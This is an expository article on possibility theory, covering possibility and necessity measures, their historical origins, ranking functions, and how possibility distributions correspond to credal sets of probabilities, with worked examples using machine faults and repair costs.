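# Possibility theory: possibility and necessity measures, their link to sets of probabilities, and rescaling when candidates are ruled out

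## Two kinds of uncertainty and the origins of possibility theory

Possibility theory is a mathematical way to represent uncertainty when information is incomplete. It gives each event two numbers between 0 and 1, where probability theory gives one. The degree of possibility measures how compatible the event is with what someone knows, and the degree of necessity measures how far that knowledge implies the event. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the theory in 1978. From the 1980s on, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work in Toulouse, developed it into a general account of partial belief, and people have since applied it to risk analysis, scheduling and database queries. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked out much the same idea three decades before Zadeh, for different reasons.

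### Variability and missing information

In *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, Dubois separates variability, which belongs to the phenomenon and which we can estimate from data, from incomplete information, which belongs to a person and may vanish once that person looks up the answer. Dubois's example of variability is the rainfall in Siena, which changes from day to day, and weather records show how often it takes each value. The example of incomplete information is the birth date of the president of Brazil, which does not change. A few people know it, most could give a rough range, and statistics on the birth dates of other presidents would hardly help.

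A single probability distribution can blur the two kinds of uncertainty. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, compares a fair die that has been tested many times with a new die that has never been thrown. For the tested die, a probability of 1/6 per face summarizes observed frequencies. For the new die, there is no reason to favour any face, so Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to cases that nothing distinguishes, also yields 1/6 per face. Both dice get the same distribution, although only the tested die's is based on observed throws.

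This may be harmless for a single throw, and Dubois accepts that ignorance and randomness can lead to the same bets. The problem appears over many trials. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) repeats an argument by the philosopher Henry Kyburg about a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Someone who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 anyway and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. That prediction is correct for a fair coin but absurdly specific for a coin the person knows nothing about, since a probability of 0.6 would put the count near 600,000.

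A Bayesian, who represents every state of knowledge by one probability distribution, can reply by spreading probability over the possible biases instead of fixing heads at 1/2. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/3, against 1/4 for the fair coin. The tosses are no longer independent, and Kyburg's argument fails. But the Bayesian can distinguish the two coins only by representing ignorance as a distribution over the bias, and ignorance doesn't determine which distribution to use. Someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about its square, which is the chance of two heads in a row, and so has no more reason to spread probability evenly over the bias than over its square. Yet an even spread over the bias gives probability 1/2 to a bias below 1/2, while an even spread over its square gives it 1/4.

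Dubois gives a simpler example of the same instability. A person who has no idea whether there is life outside Earth assigns probability 1/2 to life and 1/2 to no life. If the options are instead animal life, plant life only, and no life, the same person assigns 1/3 to each, so the probability of life rises to 2/3 even though only the wording has changed.

This is because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. A low probability for an event means a high probability against it, so one number cannot distinguish disbelief (strong evidence against) from lack of belief (no evidence in favour). Dubois argues that representing complete ignorance, where there is no evidence either way, requires two functions, one for certainty and one for plausibility.

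Defenders of single probabilities have an argument for the rule. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti measured belief by the price a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 euro if the event occurs, on condition that the person also sells such tickets at that price. Someone who prices heads at 0.40 and tails at 0.40 will have to sell both for 0.80 and pay out 1 euro whatever happens. Prices that avoid such a sure loss, known as a Dutch book, satisfy the laws of probability. The argument is weak because it requires the buying and selling prices to be equal. Halpern observes that bid and ask prices in the stock market need not be equal, and a person who buys either ticket at 0.40 and sells either at 0.60 faces no sure loss. If the two prices may differ, de Finetti's argument supports a pair of bounds rather than a single probability.

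### The basic terms

In an example from Halpern's paper, a bag holds 100 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | One way things might be; exactly one state is actual | The marble is blue |
| Event | A set of states; it occurs if the actual state is among them | "Blue or yellow" |
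| Probability distribution | A number of at least 0 for each state, adding up to 1 | Red 0.3, blue 0.2, yellow 0.5 |
| Candidate distribution (θ) | A probability distribution that might be the true one | The distribution for a bag with 20 blue marbles |
| Likelihood | The probability that a candidate gives to the data | After one blue draw, 0.2 for that candidate |
| Credal set | A set of probability distributions, usually convex, that fit what is known | Red 0.3, blue *a*, yellow 0.7 − *a*, for every *a* from 0 to 0.7 |
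| Lower and upper probability | The smallest and largest probability that members of the credal set give an event | Blue: 0 and 0.7. Red: 0.3 and 0.3 |

"Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The bag allows only 71 mixtures of blue and yellow, but the credal set also includes all the proportions between them.

Newcomers often confuse likelihood with probability. For a given candidate, the probabilities of the possible draws add up to 1, but the likelihoods of the different candidates after an observed draw need not. After a blue marble is drawn, the candidates with 0, 20 and 70 blue marbles have likelihoods 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The draw rules out the first candidate and is 3.5 times as probable under the third as under the second.

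Lower and upper probabilities separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The colour of the draw is random, but the chance of red is exactly 0.3, so the bounds for red coincide. The bounds for blue differ by 0.7 because of ignorance about the bag. A fair coin has lower and upper probability 1/2 for heads, while a coin of completely unknown bias has 0 and 1. The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability of its complement, so either set of bounds determines the other.

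The name "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. In a 1985 passage reproduced in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi argues that a person can hold a wide set without being confused, having calmly judged that the evidence makes any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary".

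The bounds do not always preserve all the information in the set of probabilities. Halpern describes two further bags of 100 marbles. In the first, at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the second, the numbers of blue and yellow marbles are equal. Every event has the same lower and upper probability in both cases. But if we learn that the marble drawn is not red, the probability that it is blue must be 1/2 for the second bag, while it can be as low as 0 for the first.

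People's choices also suggest that they do not use a single probability distribution. With the 30 red marbles, most people would rather bet on red than on blue, which implies that red is more probable than blue. Most would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that blue is more probable than red. No single distribution allows both. This is a version of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox from 1961. Dubois suggests that people judge each bet by its worst case. This fits the observed choices, since the lower probability is 0.3 for red and 0 for blue, and 0.7 for "blue or yellow" and 0.3 for "red or yellow". The choices are evidence against single probabilities as a description of behaviour, but they do not settle whether people are choosing reasonably, and a committed Bayesian will call them a mistake.

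### From potential surprise to possibility

Philosophers have discussed possibility and necessity since Aristotle, mostly as all-or-nothing notions. Shackle made possibility a matter of degree because he was dissatisfied with how economics treated decisions. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he rejected the use of probabilities as weights in decisions (Earl and Littleboy, 2014, *Potential Surprise and Choice*). In Shackle's view, an investor can never list all the outcomes of a venture. This is a problem for probabilities because they must add up to 1. An investor who has given two outcomes 1/2 each and then thinks of a third has to lower the probabilities of the first two to make room for it.

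Shackle's substitute was the degree of potential surprise, which runs from 0 for an outcome that would not surprise the investor at all up to a maximum for one that the investor rules out. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a third outcome can be added with zero surprise without changing the others. At least one outcome must have zero surprise, and an event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. If steady sales carry zero surprise and a collapse carries a high degree, "steady sales or a collapse" carries zero. Reversing the scale gives degrees of possibility. The idea reached philosophers mainly through Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. Derbyshire (2026) takes it up for risk assessment, with a focus on decisions that change the range of possible outcomes.

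David Lewis came to graded possibility from the philosophy of language, by asking what makes a counterfactual such as "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat" true. Roughly, it is true if some world in which the speaker is rich and buys the boat is closer to the actual world than any in which the speaker is rich and does not. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis called the resulting ranking comparative possibility. It orders worlds by how closely they resemble the world of reference, without assigning them numbers. Its key axiom is that if A is at least as possible as B, then "A or C" is at least as possible as "B or C". Dubois and Prade report in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that Dubois later proposed the same axiom independently, while looking for a counterpart to comparative probability.

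L. Jonathan Cohen, another philosopher, was concerned with proof in court. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and there is no testimony about any individual. The probability that a given spectator climbed over the fence is 0.501. If a civil case is decided on the balance of probability, the organisers win against that spectator. By the same reasoning, they win against everyone else and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though 499 people have already paid.

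Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, because it makes the two litigants divide a fixed amount of merit between them. Without the rule, both sides can have weak cases, as they do here. The example shows that a probability of 0.501 should not suffice for a verdict, but it is less clear that the rule for negation is at fault, since a court could keep ordinary probabilities and also demand evidence about the particular defendant. Under Cohen's degrees of provability, a hypothesis and its negation can both have degree zero, but at most one can have a positive degree. Dubois and Prade identify these degrees with what they call necessity.

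Zadeh was interested in meaning and wanted a way to compute with vague statements such as "John is young". *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) starts from fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees. An age of 28, for example, belongs to the fuzzy set "young" to a degree of about 0.7. Someone who hears only that John is young can then take 0.7 as the degree of possibility that he is 28. Zadeh held that the imprecision of ordinary language is mainly a matter of possibility rather than probability. He took the word "possibilistic" from Brian Gaines and Ladislav Kohout, who had coined it in a paper on automata.

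To explain the difference from probability, Zadeh considered how many eggs Hans eats for breakfast:

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Possibility here is the ease with which Hans can eat a given number of eggs. He can easily eat four, so the possibility of four is 1, even though he never eats that many. Zadeh concluded that an event can be highly possible without being highly probable, but that an impossible event must be improbable.

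The drawback of this example is that ease describes Hans's appetite rather than anyone's knowledge. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, distinguish feasibility ("it is possible to") from consistency with what one knows ("it is possible that"). Shackle used the second, epistemic sense, and "possible" has that meaning from here on. The two senses can differ sharply because epistemic possibility depends on the observer's information. A guest who has seen the kitchen and knows that it held only three eggs should give six eggs this morning an epistemic possibility of 0, however easily Hans could have eaten them. A guest who knows only Hans's capacity might reasonably use the ease figures as epistemic degrees.

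Dubois and Prade wanted a theory of partial belief that could be used alongside probability and did not depend on vague language. They developed it in a qualitative and a quantitative form. In the qualitative form, only the order of the degrees matters, as with Lewis, which suits logical reasoning from rules that have exceptions. In the quantitative form, the numbers themselves matter, and Dubois and Prade relate them to sets of probabilities. The possibility of an event is an upper probability, and its necessity is the corresponding lower probability.

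## Possibility and necessity measures

The qualitative and quantitative forms of the theory use the same definitions. A possibility distribution, π, gives each state a degree from 0 to 1. A state has degree 0 if a person's knowledge rules it out and degree 1 if nothing the person knows counts against it, so several states can have degree 1 at once.

Suppose a machine has stopped, and a technician knows it has exactly one of three faults, a, b or c. Fault a is the usual one. Fault b would surprise the technician, and fault c would be more surprising. The technician's distribution is π(a) = 1, π(b) = 0.4 and π(c) = 0.2.

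The possibility measure Π extends these degrees from states to events. An event is as possible as its most possible state:

Π(A) = the largest π(s) among the states s in A

"The fault is b or c" therefore has possibility 0.4, the degree of b. Fault c makes no difference because it is less plausible than b. If there are infinitely many states, their degrees may have no largest value. The definition then uses the supremum, the smallest number that none of the degrees exceeds.

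The necessity measure N gives the certainty of an event. An event is certain to the extent that its opposite is impossible:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

The opposite of "the fault is a" is "the fault is b or c", which has possibility 0.4, so the technician is certain of a to degree 0.6. With three states there are eight events:

| Event | Possibility Π | Most possible state outside the event | Necessity N |
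|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | a (1) | 0 |
| a | 1 | b (0.4) | 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | a (1) | 0 |
| c | 0.2 | a (1) | 0 |
| a or b | 1 | c (0.2) | 0.8 |
| a or c | 1 | b (0.4) | 0.6 |
| b or c | 0.4 | a (1) | 0 |
| a, b or c | 1 | none | 1 |

### Rules for "or", "and" and "not"

To find the most possible state in "A or B", we can take the most possible state in A and the most possible state in B and keep the better of the two. This gives the rule known as maxitivity:

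Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

A matching rule for necessity follows from it. "A and B" is false if A is false or B is false, so

N(A and B) = 1 − Π(not A or not B) = 1 − max(Π(not A), Π(not B)) = min(N(A), N(B))

In the example, "a or b" has necessity 0.8 and "a or c" has necessity 0.6. Both are true only if the fault is a, which has necessity 0.6. A conjunction is thus as certain as its least certain part. Dubois and Prade credit Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus with the corresponding rule for arguments, that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise.

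For an event and its opposite, the key fact is that some state has degree 1. That state lies either in A or outside it, so

max(Π(A), Π(not A)) = 1

If N(A) is above 0, then Π(not A) is below 1, so Π(A) must be 1. An event must therefore be fully possible before it can be even slightly certain, and at most one of N(A) and Π(A) can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Either the necessity is 0 and the possibility can vary, as with fault b, or the possibility is 1 and the necessity can vary, as with fault a. When the necessity is 0 and the possibility is 1, the person has no view either way.

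These rules also give an account of ungraded belief if we count an event as believed when its necessity is above 0. The technician then believes that the fault is a, and that it is a or b. By the minimum rule, anyone who believes two things also believes their conjunction, and nobody can believe both an event and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting set of beliefs is consistent and contains everything that follows from any finite number of its members.

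### Normalisation as consistency

A distribution is normalised if at least one state has degree 1. The list of states is exhaustive, so one of them must be the actual state, and it makes no sense to give every state a degree below 1. Dubois and Prade therefore treat normalisation as the condition for a consistent state of knowledge.

If the technician finds that fault a is absent and sets π(a) to 0 but leaves the other degrees alone, the largest degree, called the height, falls to 0.4, and the distribution is subnormal. Fault b still has possibility 0.4, but its necessity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it is more certain than it is possible. Worse, "none of the three" has necessity 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, although the technician knows that there is a fault. Rescaling the degrees so that the largest is 1 again removes both absurdities.

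A subnormal distribution can also be a sign that the list is missing a state, such as a fourth fault nobody thought of, or that the pieces of information behind the distribution conflict. Dubois and Prade measure the conflict as 1 minus the height, which is 0.6 here.

The distributions for total ignorance and complete knowledge are the two extremes, and both are always normalised. In total ignorance, every state has degree 1, so every non-empty event is fully possible and only the event containing every state is at all certain. If the technician then learns that fault b comes in two varieties and gives each degree 1, the possibility and necessity of b do not change. With equal probabilities, the probability of b would change, as in the example of life outside Earth. In complete knowledge, one state has degree 1 and the rest have degree 0, so each event is either certain or impossible.

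Between the extremes, someone knows only that the actual state lies in some set E. States in E have degree 1 and the others have degree 0. An event is then possible if it shares a state with E, which means it is logically consistent with what the person knows. It is necessary if it includes all of E, which means it follows logically from what the person knows. The graded measures extend both notions to knowledge that is a matter of degree.

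### Specificity and α-cuts

One distribution is more specific than another if it gives no candidate a higher degree and at least one candidate a lower degree, so that it rules out more. The technician's distribution is more specific than total ignorance and less specific than knowing that the fault is a. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. For example, if a colleague swaps the degrees of b and c, the colleague's distribution contains different information from the technician's, but neither is more specific than the other.

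A piece of information usually fits many possibility distributions. Dubois and Prade choose among them by the principle of minimal specificity, which forbids ruling out any hypothesis not known to be impossible. They therefore give each state the highest degree of possibility that the information allows.

The three-fault distribution could have come from two judgments. Suppose the technician is certain to degree at least 0.6 that the fault is a. Then "b or c" has possibility at most 0.4, and the least specific distribution gives a, b and c the degrees 1, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose the technician is also certain to degree at least 0.8 that the fault is a or b. On its own, this limits only c, to 0.2, and gives the degrees 1, 1 and 0.2. Both limits apply, so each fault gets the smaller of its two degrees, and the result is 1, 0.4 and 0.2. A lower degree for b would require knowledge that the technician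 does not have.

Adding a report that the fault is b or c, with certainty at least 0.3, limits a to 0.7 and makes the combined degrees 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The height falls to 0.7 because the report contradicts the technician's belief in a, and no normalised distribution can satisfy both.

The statement "Fault b is possible to degree at least 0.4" sets no upper limit on any degree of possibility, so the least specific distribution that fits it is total ignorance. Yet people often use such statements to give information. In one of Dubois and Prade's examples, someone says that the museum may be open this afternoon, meaning that there is positive reason to think any opening time is a real option. Dubois and Prade represent this with a separate measure, guaranteed possibility, which is the smallest degree among the states of an event instead of the largest. It uses a second distribution, which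 records how much observation supports each state. Minimal specificity is then reversed, and a state that nobody has observed is provisionally treated as impossible.

The α-cut of a distribution is the set of states whose possibility is at least α. In the three-fault example, the cut is {a} for α above 0.4, {a, b} for α above 0.2 and up to 0.4, and {a, b, c} for positive α up to 0.2. The necessities of these cuts are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a distribution amounts to a series of nested sets that become more certain as they widen. An event's necessity equals that of the largest cut it contains. For example, "a or c" contains {a} but not {a, b}, so its necessity is 0.6.

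Cuts are especially useful for numerical quantities. Suppose that a repair could take from one to five hours, that three hours is fully possible, and that possibility falls linearly to 0 at one and five hours. The 0.5-cut runs from two to four hours, and the technician is certain to degree 0.5 that the true time lies within it. If a second repair has the same distribution and nothing is known that connects the two times, the cuts add, so the 0.5-cut for the total time runs from four to eight hours.

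### The possibility of a conjunction

The possibilities of A and B are enough to find the possibility of "A or B", but not that of "A and B". A state in both events is in each of them, so the conjunction cannot be more possible than its less possible part. It may be much less possible. In each row below, A has possibility 1 and B has possibility 0.4:

| A | B | A and B | Possibility of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
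| a or b | b | b | 0.4 |
| a or c | b or c | c | 0.2 |
| a | b | none of the three | 0 |

Necessity has the same gap for "or", since "a or b" can have a higher necessity than either a or b alone. The technician is certain of a to degree 0.6 and of b to degree 0, but of "a or b" to degree 0.8. If nothing is known about a coin toss, heads and tails each have necessity 0, while "heads or tails" has necessity 1.

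Dubois and Prade call two events unrelated if the possibility of their conjunction equals the smaller of their possibilities. A lower value means that, as far as the person knows, the events exclude each other to some extent. If there is a second machine of the same type, and nothing is known to connect its fault with the first machine's, the least specific distribution over pairs of faults gives each pair the smaller of its two degrees, so "b in the first machine and c in the second" has possibility 0.2. This is a weaker assumption than independence, because the minimum is the highest value that the separate degrees permit, whereas a probabilist needs a positive reason to treat the faults as independent before multiplying their probabilities.

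### Possibility, probability and truth

Possibility differs most sharply from probability in its rule for "or". Suppose the machine had a thousand rare faults, each with possibility 0.2. The possibility of "one of the rare faults" would still be 0.2. The faults' probabilities, by contrast, would add up, so the machine might be more likely to have some rare fault than the usual one. Reducing good repair records to possibilities would lose valuable information.

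The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism with a fair coin. If the coin cannot land on its edge, at least one of heads and tails must have possibility 1, and since the coin is fair, the natural choice is to give 1 to both. A coin of completely unknown bias gets the same distribution, so possibility treats knowledge of a fair chance as if it were ignorance. A single probability distribution can also fail to distinguish the two coins, but by making the opposite error. The criticism seems right against any claim that possibility could replace probability, though it is a weaker objection to using the theory to represent missing information.

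A fair lottery with 10,000 tickets shows an advantage of this coarseness. Suppose a person believes whatever has a probability above 0.99. That person believes of each ticket that it will lose and so, if beliefs combine, that every ticket will lose, even though one must win. With possibilities, a person who treats the tickets alike must give degree 1 to the possibility that any given ticket wins. "This ticket will lose" then has necessity 0 for every ticket, so the person does not believe it of any of them and the contradiction does not arise. However, the person also cannot express how unlikely any one ticket is to win.

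Possibility is also easy to confuse with the degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, since both theories use fuzzy sets. If we know that someone's height is 178 cm, "this person is tall" may be true to degree 0.6, because "tall" is vague. Degrees of possibility arise in the reverse situation, when we are told that Sophia is tall but do not know her height, as with John's age in Zadeh's example. "Sophia's height is 178 cm" then has a degree of possibility, but the statement is either true or false.

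Degrees of truth and degrees of possibility also obey different rules. In the usual fuzzy logic, a conjunction is only as true as its least true part. If "the belt is worn" is true to degree 0.4 and its negation to degree 0.6, then "the belt is worn and not worn" is true to degree 0.4, which is arguable for a borderline belt. But "the fault is b and is not b" has possibility 0, because no state makes it true.

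The encyclopedia objects that people of 190 cm and 210 cm are both fully tall, so anyone who learns that Sophia is tall must find both heights fully possible. This follows only if "Sophia is tall" is all the person knows. The statement sets an upper limit on each height's possibility, and general knowledge about human heights can set a stricter one for 210 cm. Under minimal specificity, each height's possibility equals its strictest upper limit.

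### Ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory that is formally very close to possibility theory but starts from disbelief. A ranking function gives each state a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity. Rank 0 means that the person does not disbelieve the state, higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, and at least one state must have rank 0. The rank of an event is the lowest rank among its states. To believe an event is to disbelieve its opposite, which means giving the opposite a rank above 0. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn emphasise in *Ranking Theory* that this allows one theory to cover both belief as taking something to be true and the firmness of that belief.

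Any ranking function can be turned into a possibility measure. Dubois and Prade set Π(A) = 2^(−rank of A), so ranks 0, 1 and 2 for the three faults become possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The rule for "or" carries over because the lowest rank becomes the highest possibility. The reverse conversion does not always work. For example, no base gives whole-number ranks for both 0.4 and 0.2. Dubois and Prade conclude that numerical possibility theory includes ranking theory as a special case.

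Spohn's ranks also suggest one reason to take a maximum instead of a sum. Dubois and Prade describe ranks as orders of magnitude of very small probabilities. If rank 2 stands for a probability of about 0.01 and rank 5 for about 0.00001, the probability that one or the other event happens is about 0.01001. The smaller probability barely changes the total, so the combined event keeps rank 2.

Using whole numbers matters when there are infinitely many states. Suppose that state 0 has possibility 1 and that states 1, 2, 3 and so on have possibilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Each later state has possibility below 1, so a person with this distribution believes of each one that it is not actual. Together these beliefs imply that state 0 is actual. But the supremum of the later possibilities is 1, so "state 0 is actual" has necessity 0, and the person does not believe it. Ranks avoid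 this because whole numbers above 0 cannot get arbitrarily close to 0.

Using whole numbers also suggests a way to measure disbelief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older account of the subject, Sophia stands on the Stephansplatz in Vienna while passers-by tell her, one by one, that Vienna is the capital of Austria. If she disbelieves it at first, her rank for the claim is the number of people it takes to end her disbelief. This works only if the passers-by are independent and each is minimally reliable. Franz Huber has used this idea to argue that people's disbelief must follow the ranking rules if their beliefs are to stay consistent and logically complete as new evidence arrives.

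### Ordinal and numerical scales

The maximum and minimum rules depend only on the order of the degrees. If the technician squares all three degrees, they become 1, 0.16 and 0.04, but the ranking of events by possibility stays the same, and so does the ranking by necessity. For many purposes, it is therefore enough to know that a is more plausible than b and b more plausible than c.

Dubois and Prade distinguish several scales, from a bare ordering to numbers. A bare ordering can rank a state as the least plausible on the list but cannot mark it as impossible. A finite scale of labels, such as "normal", "surprising" and "impossible", includes a level for impossible states. Ranks add equal steps between the levels. On the numerical scale from 0 to 1, degrees can also be multiplied and divided, so a degree of 0.4 is twice a degree of 0.2.

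An ordinal scale can even support decisions. Dubois and Prade describe a cautious rule in which each option has a value in each state, and a bad result counts against an option only to the extent that the state is plausible. An option's score is the smallest value, across all states s, of max(1 − π(s), value of the option in s). Suppose the technician could carry only the spare part for fault a, which is worth 1 if the fault is a and 0 otherwise. The three maxima are 1, 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.6. A heavy kit that is worth 0.7 whatever the fault scores 0.7, so the technician should take the kit. The rule uses only comparisons, but plausibility and value must share a scale so that the technician can compare the kit's value with the certainty that the fault is not b. Dubois and Prade acknowledge that such rules often leave options tied when one is clearly better.

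Numerical degrees of possibility are harder to justify, because the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 has to mean something. One answer is to treat a degree of possibility as an upper probability. In *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) looked for another interpretation based on betting odds. They used Smets's transferable belief model, in which a person's bets obey the laws of probability but the underlying degrees of belief need not. Bets can therefore provide evidence about those degrees without being identical to them.

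### Whether people reason this way

Possibility theory is mainly about how to represent incomplete knowledge well, but psychologists have also asked whether it describes human judgement. In 2003, Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné studied whether people's judgements follow the maximum and minimum rules. Whether an experiment can distinguish these rules from those of probability depends on the events it uses. For mutually exclusive outcomes, such as faults b and c, probability requires the judgement of "b or c" to equal the sum of the separate judgements, while possibility theory requires it to equal the larger of the two.

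Conjunctions are less useful for this purpose. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe how people can judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts because it better resembles their picture of the case. This violates the laws of probability, but an analogous judgement about possibility would also violate possibility theory, because any state that makes "A and B" true also makes A true.

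In support of the qualitative theory, Dubois and Prade cite experiments suggesting that people sometimes follow the rules of possibility theory rather than probability. In these situations, people assume the world is in its normal state and jump to the conclusion that holds there, as a technician might go straight to fault a. This supports ordering states by normality, but it does not show that people attach numbers to those states or combine the numbers by taking maxima.

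In *A psychological study of bipolarity in the possibilistic framework*, Da Silva Neves and Raufaste examined whether it is psychologically plausible to treat positive and negative information differently. Guaranteed possibility is based on this distinction between observed cases, which support a state, and constraints, which rule states out.

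## The set of probabilities behind a possibility measure

We can read a degree of possibility as a limit on probability. If the technician gives fault c possibility 0.2, then c may have any probability up to 0.2. The credal set of a possibility distribution π consists of every probability distribution P that respects all such limits:

P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A

These upper limits also imply lower limits. Because P(not A) is at most Π(not A), P(A) is at least 1 − Π(not A), which is N(A). Every member of the credal set therefore gives an event a probability between its necessity and its possibility.

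With degrees of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 for faults a, b and c, most of these conditions are redundant. Any event that includes a has possibility 1, which limits nothing, and the limit of 0.4 on b follows from the limit of 0.4 on "b or c". Two conditions remain:

P(c) ≤ 0.2 and P(b or c) ≤ 0.4

The distributions that meet both conditions form a four-sided region, and every member is a weighted average of its four corners:

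| P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Some of the bounds this corner reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Π(a) = 1, N(b) = 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Π(b) = 0.4, N(a) = 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Π(c) = 0.2, N(a or b) = 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Π(b or c) = 0.4, N(a) = 0.6 |

### Why the bounds are exact

By definition, no member of the credal set gives an event more than its possibility. For Π to be the upper probability, some member must also give the event exactly that much. With finitely many states, we can always construct such a member.

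Take any non-empty event A, and let s be its most possible state, so that π(s) = Π(A). Because π is normalised, some state t has degree 1. Let P give probability π(s) to s and the remaining 1 − π(s) to t. If s itself has degree 1, P gives everything to s. To see that P belongs to the credal set, compare P(B) with Π(B) for any event B:

- If B contains t, then Π(B) = 1, and P(B) cannot be higher.
- If B contains s but not t, then P(B) = π(s), which is at most Π(B).
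- If B contains neither, then P(B) = 0.

So P is a member. P(A) is at least π(s), because s is in A, and at most Π(A), which equals π(s). Π(A) is therefore the largest probability that any member gives A. The smallest is 1 minus the largest probability of "not A", or 1 − Π(not A) = N(A).

For fault c, the construction puts 0.2 on c and 0.8 on a, which is the third corner in the table. With infinitely many states, the supremum replaces the maximum, and there may be no member that reaches the bound.

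The proof depends on normalisation. With the subnormal degrees 0, 0.4 and 0.2, the event containing all three faults has possibility 0.4, but every probability distribution gives it probability 1, so the credal set is empty.

### A test using α-cuts

Twenty states give more than a million events, so checking P(A) ≤ Π(A) for each one is impractical. A much shorter test uses only the α-cuts. P belongs to the credal set if and only if, for every α from 0 to 1,

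P(the α-cut of π) ≥ 1 − α

In *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models*, Martin and Patel (2026) credit Couso and colleagues with proving this in 2001.

Every member passes the test. The states outside an α-cut all have possibility below α, so the cut has necessity at least 1 − α, and every member gives it at least that much probability. Conversely, suppose P passes the test, and let B be an event with possibility β below 1. For any α above β, no state of B is in the α-cut, so P(B) is at most 1 − (1 − α) = α. Since α can be as close to β as we like, P(B) is at most β.

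The test must use every α, even though the cuts change only at the degrees that π takes. Suppose we check the three-fault example only at 0.2, 0.4 and 1. At 0.4 the cut is {a, b}, which needs probability at least 0.6, and the conditions at 0.2 and 1 always hold. The distribution (0, 0.6, 0.4) would pass, although it gives "b or c" probability 1. It fails at α = 0.41, because the cut shrinks to {a}, which needs probability at least 0.59.

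*Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) avoids the problem by using the states whose possibility is strictly greater than α. We then need to check only the degrees that π takes. At α = 0.4 the condition is P(a) ≥ 0.6, and at α = 0.2 it is P(a or b) ≥ 0.8. These are the two conditions we started with, stated for the opposite events. The paper also compares how many numbers each representation needs. A general lower probability on *n* states needs up to 2ⁿ − 2, whereas a possibility distribution needs at most *n* − 1. For 20 states, that is 1,048,574 against 19.

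Raner (2026) also gives the test a statistical reading in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*. If we draw a fault at random from any member of the credal set and look up its possibility, the chance of finding a degree of 0.2 or less is at most 0.2, and the chance of 0.4 or less is at most 0.4. The same bound holds at every level between 0 and 1, so low degrees are at least as rare as low values of a number drawn uniformly from that range.

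These chances are exactly 0.2 and 0.4 for one member of the three-fault set, the corner (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which gives the less possible faults as much probability as the limits allow. Martin and Patel call such a member the "most diffuse" in the set and use it when they need a single probability distribution to stand in for a possibility measure.

The cuts also give bounds on expected values. For a quantity that is never negative, such as a repair bill, Raner gives the upper expected value as an average over α from 0 to 1 of the largest value the quantity takes in the α-cut. Suppose that faults a, b and c cost 100, 300 and 500 euros to repair. The largest bill is 100 for α above 0.4, 300 for α between 0.2 and 0.4, and 500 for α below 0.2. The upper expected bill is

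0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 220 euros

The most diffuse corner reaches this value. The lowest expected bill is 100 euros, at the corner where fault a is certain.

### Which sets of probabilities have this form

So far we have derived a set of probabilities from a possibility distribution. In practice, a person may start with partial information about probabilities and want to know whether a possibility distribution can represent it. Dubois and Prade showed in 1992 that it is sufficient for the information to consist of lower bounds on the probabilities of nested sets.

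Suppose an engineer says that a worn part will last between 4 and 6 more months with probability at least 0.5, between 3 and 8 months with probability at least 0.8, and between 1 and 12 months for certain. Each statement limits the possibility of lifetimes outside its interval, to 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively. Giving each lifetime the strictest limit that applies to it produces this distribution:

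| Remaining life | Possibility |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months | 1 |
| Elsewhere between 3 and 8 months | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere between 1 and 12 months | 0.2 |
| Any other length | 0 |

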